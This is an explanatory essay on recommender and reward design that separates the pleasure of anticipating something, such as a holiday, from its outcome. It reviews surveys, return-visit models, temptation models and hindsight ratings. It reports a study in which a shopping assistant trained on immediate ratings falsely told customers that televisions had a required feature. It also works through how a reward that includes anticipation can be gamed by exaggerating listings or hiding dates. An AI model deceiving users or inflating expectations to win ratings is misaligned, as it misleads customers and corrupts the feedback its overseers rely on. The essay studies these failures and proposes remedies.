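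The informed lottery buyer described earlier loses an average of €1.50 per ticket in exchange for a few days of daydreaming. Their expectations are accurate, so if they are glad to spend the money this way, a system should count the daydreams as a benefit. One ticket a week costs about €78 a year after average winnings. That may be a fair price, but for someone who wants a weekend away and can't afford it, the money would be better spent on the trip. The daydreams also don't justify lottery advertisements that make winning look likely.

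The holiday browser meets the conditions if they know they will book about one trip a year, enjoy their evenings of browsing and would choose to keep them. The site can then show them beautiful houses without pushing them to book. If they say every spring that they will go in the summer and never do, their expectations may be inaccurate and the browsing may be replacing the trip. The site could ask whether they would like help choosing a date. If they answer that they no longer want to travel and just like the pictures, the daydreams should still count as a benefit.

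A feed that keeps people expecting something better in the next video usually fails all three conditions. They keep watching because they expect more than they get, and they may lose sleep as a result. The philosophers Schuster and Lazar, whom Brown quotes, note that someone can fall for clickbait about a forgotten celebrity and still prefer not to be the kind of person who does. A good television serial also makes viewers look forward to the next episode, but they know what they are waiting for, and the next episode usually delivers it. If they are happy to spend a week wondering who did it, that anticipation is one of the serial's benefits.

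## Methods for learning preferences that separate anticipation from outcomes

Clicks don't show how much people enjoy looking forward to a trip or how much they enjoy the trip itself. Researchers have tried to measure both by asking people questions, tracking what they do later, modelling why they choose what they choose, and letting them tell the system what they want.

### A teaser against a solid item

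Suppose a site can put one of two items at the top of its page. One is a teaser about a secret island, which 30% of people click. Those who click enjoy the anticipation (+1) but feel cheated by what they find (−2). The other is a guide to good cottages, which 15% of people click. The guide gives them a little anticipation (+0.5) and is useful to read (+3).

The teaser gets twice as many clicks. Multiplying the chance of a click by the total value to the person reverses the order:

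Teaser: 0.30 × (1 − 2) = −0.30

Solid item: 0.15 × (0.5 + 3) = 0.525

People disagree about how much anticipation should count, so the table multiplies it by different weights.

| Weight on anticipation | Teaser | Solid item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

A weight of 0 counts only outcomes, and a weight of 1 counts a unit of pleasure equally whenever it comes. The solid item scores higher at both weights, so the site can rank these two items without deciding whether anticipation is a benefit. The teaser scores higher only at weights above 4.67, or above 2.1 if everyone who sees an item feels the anticipation, including people who don't click.

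A longer wait also favors the teaser. If people looked forward to each item for five days, with the same pleasure each day, the totals at a weight of 1 would be 0.30 × (5 − 2) = 0.90 for the teaser and 0.15 × (2.5 + 3) = 0.825 for the solid item. The weight therefore matters more for holidays, which people can look forward to for months, than for headlines, where curiosity lasts seconds.

The site's records contain only the two click rates. It has to get the four values from somewhere else.

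### Asking people

Surveys are the most common source. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook now asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how closely a video fits what they are interested in. As at YouTube, a model then predicts how other viewers would answer. Because few people answer, Meta also gives the model its ranking system's existing predictions of viewers' behaviour (Meta, 2026).

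Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that 48.3% of the videos the older signals picked out were ones people wanted to see, compared with 63.2% for the survey model. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes large experiments on a social media platform, using a survey measure linked to whether people keep coming back. The experiments found more engagement and retention, and less exposure to low-quality content.

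These surveys get closer to what people think of a video, but they don't separate anticipation from the outcome. Someone can truthfully answer that a video about cottages matches their interests very well, whether it left them happily planning a trip or scrolling without enjoyment. To separate the two, a holiday site would have to ask how people feel while they browse, while they wait for the trip, and during it. It could also ask them before the trip how much they expect to enjoy it, as in the test for misjudgment described earlier, since film fans forecast their own ratings better than recommenders did.

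People can also say what they wish they wanted. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles. They then recruited 6,488 new participants, who reacted to 42 articles and received a recommendation for one they hadn't seen. Each recommendation was based on the person's predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences, or chosen at random. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

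The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. All answers except the first are on a seven-point scale. Everyone eventually had to read the recommended article, whether or not they chose to.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
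| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Following people's ideals made reading less enjoyable but left them more satisfied with how they had spent their time. The study is good evidence that a system can learn people's ideals and that these differ from what they click on. It is weaker evidence that people were better off, because each person read only one article and nobody checked whether the finance tips helped. People may also say that an article on personal finance did them good because they think it should have. If the person browsing holidays would ideally spend the evening reading about pensions, a site that followed this ideal could take away an hour they enjoy.

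### Waiting to see what happens

A platform can avoid asking questions by watching whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a useful visit makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the effect of an impulsive one soon fades. They model the rate at which a person visits as

rate = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁t) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂t)]

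Here μ is the person's usual rate of visits and t is the time since each past visit. Each past visit leads to α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁ and the usefulness effect at the slower rate β₂.

Suppose β₁ is 4 per day and β₂ is 1 per day. An evening of gossip clips has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and these values are swapped for an evening with a good travel guide. Each evening leads directly to 0.5 extra visits on average. Of those 0.5 visits, an average of about 0.04 come after the first day for the clips, compared with about 0.15 for the guide. The model estimates how useful each kind of content is from this difference in timing.

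Agarwal and colleagues prove that the effects of impulses and usefulness can both be learned from enough data if they fade at different speeds and some other conditions hold. One condition is that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is rarely true of a recommender that learns from every visit. They tested the method only on simulated users. It worked well when impulses faded much faster than usefulness, and badly when both faded at the same speed.

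The method also leaves out long-term addiction. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, sensitized wanting can last for years, so this model could misclassify it as usefulness. Savouring could also bring someone back for months. Return visits may help separate brief impulses from lasting motives, but they don't separate anticipation from outcomes. They also measure success poorly for a holiday site, because someone who books a suitable cottage may not need the site again until next year. Morewedge and colleagues likewise suggest observing behaviour over a longer period, and say that comparing new users with experienced ones can reveal habits.

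For advice, it is better to ask for a rating after the person has seen the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI shopping assistants that learn from customers' ratings. A rating at the end of the conversation depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. In one example, an assistant trained on such ratings told a customer that two televisions had the high resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. As training continued, satisfaction rose while the actual value of the purchases fell.

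Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after the customer decides, and collect the rating only then. A language model predicts the result from the facts about the product, without using what the assistant said. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't improve the result by making bigger promises. In training, a language model also played the customers and gave the ratings.

The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people, who had to shop for items with particular features. Each person's true utility was −1 if they bought something without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable item, it was the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price they paid.

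| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked the two assistants about equally at first, so a developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is the strongest evidence so far that collecting feedback later can stop a system from learning to raise false hopes.

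However, the method also discards justified hopes. True utility in this study covers only whether the product was suitable and how much it cost. That is reasonable for a television, but rating a holiday only by how it turned out would ignore months of looking forward to it. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has a certain resolution than whether a family will enjoy a cottage. A site could ask guests to rate their stay afterwards, but those ratings would measure remembered utility. To account for anticipation, the site would also need to ask them while they wait for the trip.

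### Modelling temptation

Another approach uses the difference between what people choose and how they rate it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each person. Enrichment is what the person really wants to get from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Choices and ratings both mix the two:

Choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

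Rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The researchers assume that f is larger than c, because people usually think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. The table uses invented values of 0.3 for c and 0.8 for f.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
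| Going to bed | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | – |

If the site recommends only the documentary, the person watches it and gets 8. If it adds the clip, they watch that instead and get 2. If the site had only the clip, it would do best to recommend nothing, so that the person goes to bed and gets 5. Recommending the most enriching item doesn't always work, because the person may not choose it. If the documentary's temptation were 2 instead of 3, its choice score would be 3.8, and the person would go to bed without watching it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is almost four hours long, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

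Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, each time, whichever item is expected to leave the person with the most enrichment, allowing for what they might do instead. In simulations and on MovieLens data, this strategy did better than recommending what people tend to choose or what would enrich them most if they chose it.

The method depends on ratings being more thoughtful than choices. That seems likely for films but less so for chatbots, since people gave flattering responses a thumbs-up. The model also doesn't represent anticipation separately. If someone enjoys having a film on their list for four months, neither watching it nor being tempted by it explains that enjoyment.

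Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply to outings the idea that a system may recommend nothing. Their system suggests a place only if the person's enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the burden of getting there. Suppose a distant cottage has an expected benefit of 6, the journey has a burden of 5, and the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the trip is worthwhile is 69%. A system that required 80% would not recommend the cottage.

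The calculation leaves out the value of looking forward to the trip. If savouring added 2, the chance would rise to 93% and the site would recommend the cottage. The researchers tested their rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe how a real person's day would have gone without the recommendation.

Tastes also change as people use a system. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models this with effects that psychologists have studied for decades, such as growing fonder of familiar things and getting used to pleasant ones. Designers of a holiday site using such a model would have to work out which effect applied before deciding whether to show someone the same cottage again, because seeing it again could increase or reduce its appeal.

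### Giving instructions

People often know why they are using a site, and language models now make it practical to let them say so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a person's written request to the usual ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × match with the request

The holiday browser might write, "Show me beautiful houses tonight, but I'm not booking anything." Having a large language model compare every listing with every request would be too slow, so the researchers used one to judge many examples in advance and trained a faster model to imitate its judgments.

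Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film rating site, tested the system. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, requests raised people's sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. They marked 16% of recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, which is not a significant difference.

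The study was small, and w was so high (0.995) that the requests largely determined the results, so it doesn't show how to balance requests against engagement. It also doesn't show whether people would keep writing requests at home, where they rarely use the controls that platforms already offer. One participant shortened a detailed request because she didn't "want to just be given exactly what I want". She may have enjoyed finding things for herself, and a system that followed instructions perfectly could spoil that.

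Instructions can also help the people who rate a system's behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes in a driving game. The car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Some raters might prefer the route that has earned more points so far, and others the one with better decisions. A learning algorithm relies on an assumption about which standard raters use, and it learns the wrong rewards if they use a different one.

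The researchers tried three ways of getting raters to use the standard that the algorithm assumes. Showing raters the relevant numbers worked well, but this was possible only because the researchers already knew the rewards. Training raters also worked well, although training in one of the two standards didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because it had tired the raters. Changing the wording of the question helped in some cases.

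Raters comparing two chatbot replies about a holiday may likewise prefer the one that makes the person happier now or the one that leads to a better trip. A developer who asks only which reply is better will get a mixture of both preferences. Asking about anticipation and outcome separately would produce a reward for each, and the developer could then choose the weights openly. The questions may also influence what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them.

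### Rewarding hope without rewarding hype

Even with good measurements, a reward function needs somewhere to put anticipation. Most reward functions depend on the state of the world and what the system or person does. While someone waits three months for a cottage they have booked, the cottage and the booking stay the same, so such a function gives the wait no value. To include savouring, the reward must also depend on what the person expects. To include procedural utility, it must depend on how the result came about, for example on whether the person found the cottage or an AI agent picked it. In simplified form,

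Reward = O + w × (A₁ + A₂ + …) + P

where O is the value of the outcome, each A is the anticipation felt in one week of waiting, w is the weight on anticipation, and P is the value of the process.

Knox and colleagues' model for comparing clips of behaviour already takes the future into account. They describe one car speeding towards a wall and another that has escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, so adding up the rewards in each clip favours it. Their model favours the second car because its prospects have improved. But prospects matter in this model only because of what will happen later, so if the first car had a terrified passenger, the model would need a separate term for the fear.

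If the reward includes anticipation, a system can increase its reward by raising expectations. Suppose a week in a cottage is worth 6 to a guest, and each week of looking forward to it is worth 0.2 times the value the guest expects. With a ten-week wait, a weight of 1 on anticipation and no reward for the process, the reward for an honest listing is 12 for anticipation plus 6 for the stay, or 18. For a listing that leads the guest to expect 9, it is 18 + 6 = 24. Training would favour the exaggeration unless the reward subtracted more than 6 for disappointment. Similarly, if a more exciting title raised the anticipation score of the teaser about the secret island from 1 to anything above 3.75, the teaser would beat the solid item at equal weights, even though what people found was no better.

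One remedy is to credit anticipation only up to the level that accurate information would support. The exaggerated listing then earns 18, the same as the honest one. A dull listing that leads the guest to expect only 4 earns 8 + 6 = 14, so the system is still rewarded for showing people what is good about the cottage. The estimate of the stay's actual value must come from a source the system can't influence, such as earlier guests' reports, just as Liang and colleagues kept the assistant's promises out of their simulations.

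Even with this remedy, doubling the wait to 20 weeks raises the reward for the honest listing from 18 to 30, so a system might hide earlier dates. Letting people see and choose from all the available dates would prevent this. A more cautious developer could leave anticipation out of training and measure it only when testing the finished system. Training would then not reward the system for raising false hopes, but it also would not reward it for protecting harmless pleasures such as an evening's daydreaming.

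### A treatment for each reading of the holiday browser

The best method depends on why the person browses.

| Reading | What the site should measure | What it should reward |
|---|---|---|
| Savouring | Mood while browsing and waiting | Enjoyment of accurate listings, with or without a booking |
| Wanting without liking | Mood afterwards, and how long the person wanted to stay | Sessions that end when the person wants, and no recommendation when none would help |
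| Liking the browsing | Written requests, and enjoyment of the search | Variety and interesting finds |
| Misjudging the trip | Forecasts before the trip and reports during it | Stays that turn out well |

A method that suits one explanation of a person's behaviour can do harm under another. If the person enjoys anticipation itself, training on hindsight ratings alone would give no value to the evenings they spent happily looking forward to a trip. If they have an urge they don't enjoy, rewarding return visits could make the urge worse. If they misjudge how much they will enjoy trips, they could write a clear request for the kind of holiday that always disappoints them.

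The site can rarely determine for certain which explanation is right, but it can still weigh the likely results of an action. Suppose that an email with new listings is worth 2 to someone who savours trips or likes browsing, −2 to someone with an unwanted urge, and −1 to someone who misjudges trips. In the earlier worked example, the site assigned a probability of 75% to an urge, 16% to liking the browsing, 5% to misjudging and 4% to savouring. The email would then be worth about −1.2 on average, so the site shouldn't send it. Under the alternative assumption, which gave 49% to liking the browsing and 46% to an urge, the average is almost zero, so asking the person whether they want such emails would be more useful than guessing.

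### Costs and current use

Companies, including YouTube and Facebook, have deployed survey-trained ranking more than any other method here. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest also uses signals other than engagement, because its chief executive worries about content that resembles a "car crash we can't look away from". Khambatta and colleagues' ideal-preference ranking, CTRL-Rec, and training on hindsight ratings have worked in experiments with real people. The methods based on return visits and temptation have so far been tried only on simulated users or existing data.

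Surveys are cheap to run but produce little data. Suppose a holiday site asks a question on 1% of a million browsing evenings, and 5% of people answer. It gets 500 answers, and if one in a hundred of those people has a trip booked, only five answers come from people waiting for a trip. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model worked better for some users and topics than others, so a site may need extra surveys for each group. Asking only after the trip would be less intrusive, but the answers would depend on memory. Asking during the trip avoids this problem but interrupts the holiday.

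The financial cost depends on how a company makes its money. Khambatta and colleagues' ideal-preference recommendations got 23% fewer clicks than the actual-preference ones, which would hurt an advertising-funded site. But people said they would pay 19% more per month for the service, which might make up for the lost clicks on a subscription site. Nobody actually paid, so this is a weak guide to revenue. A rental site that earns a commission on bookings has a harder problem, because it makes nothing from a person who enjoys looking at cottages for many evenings but never books one.
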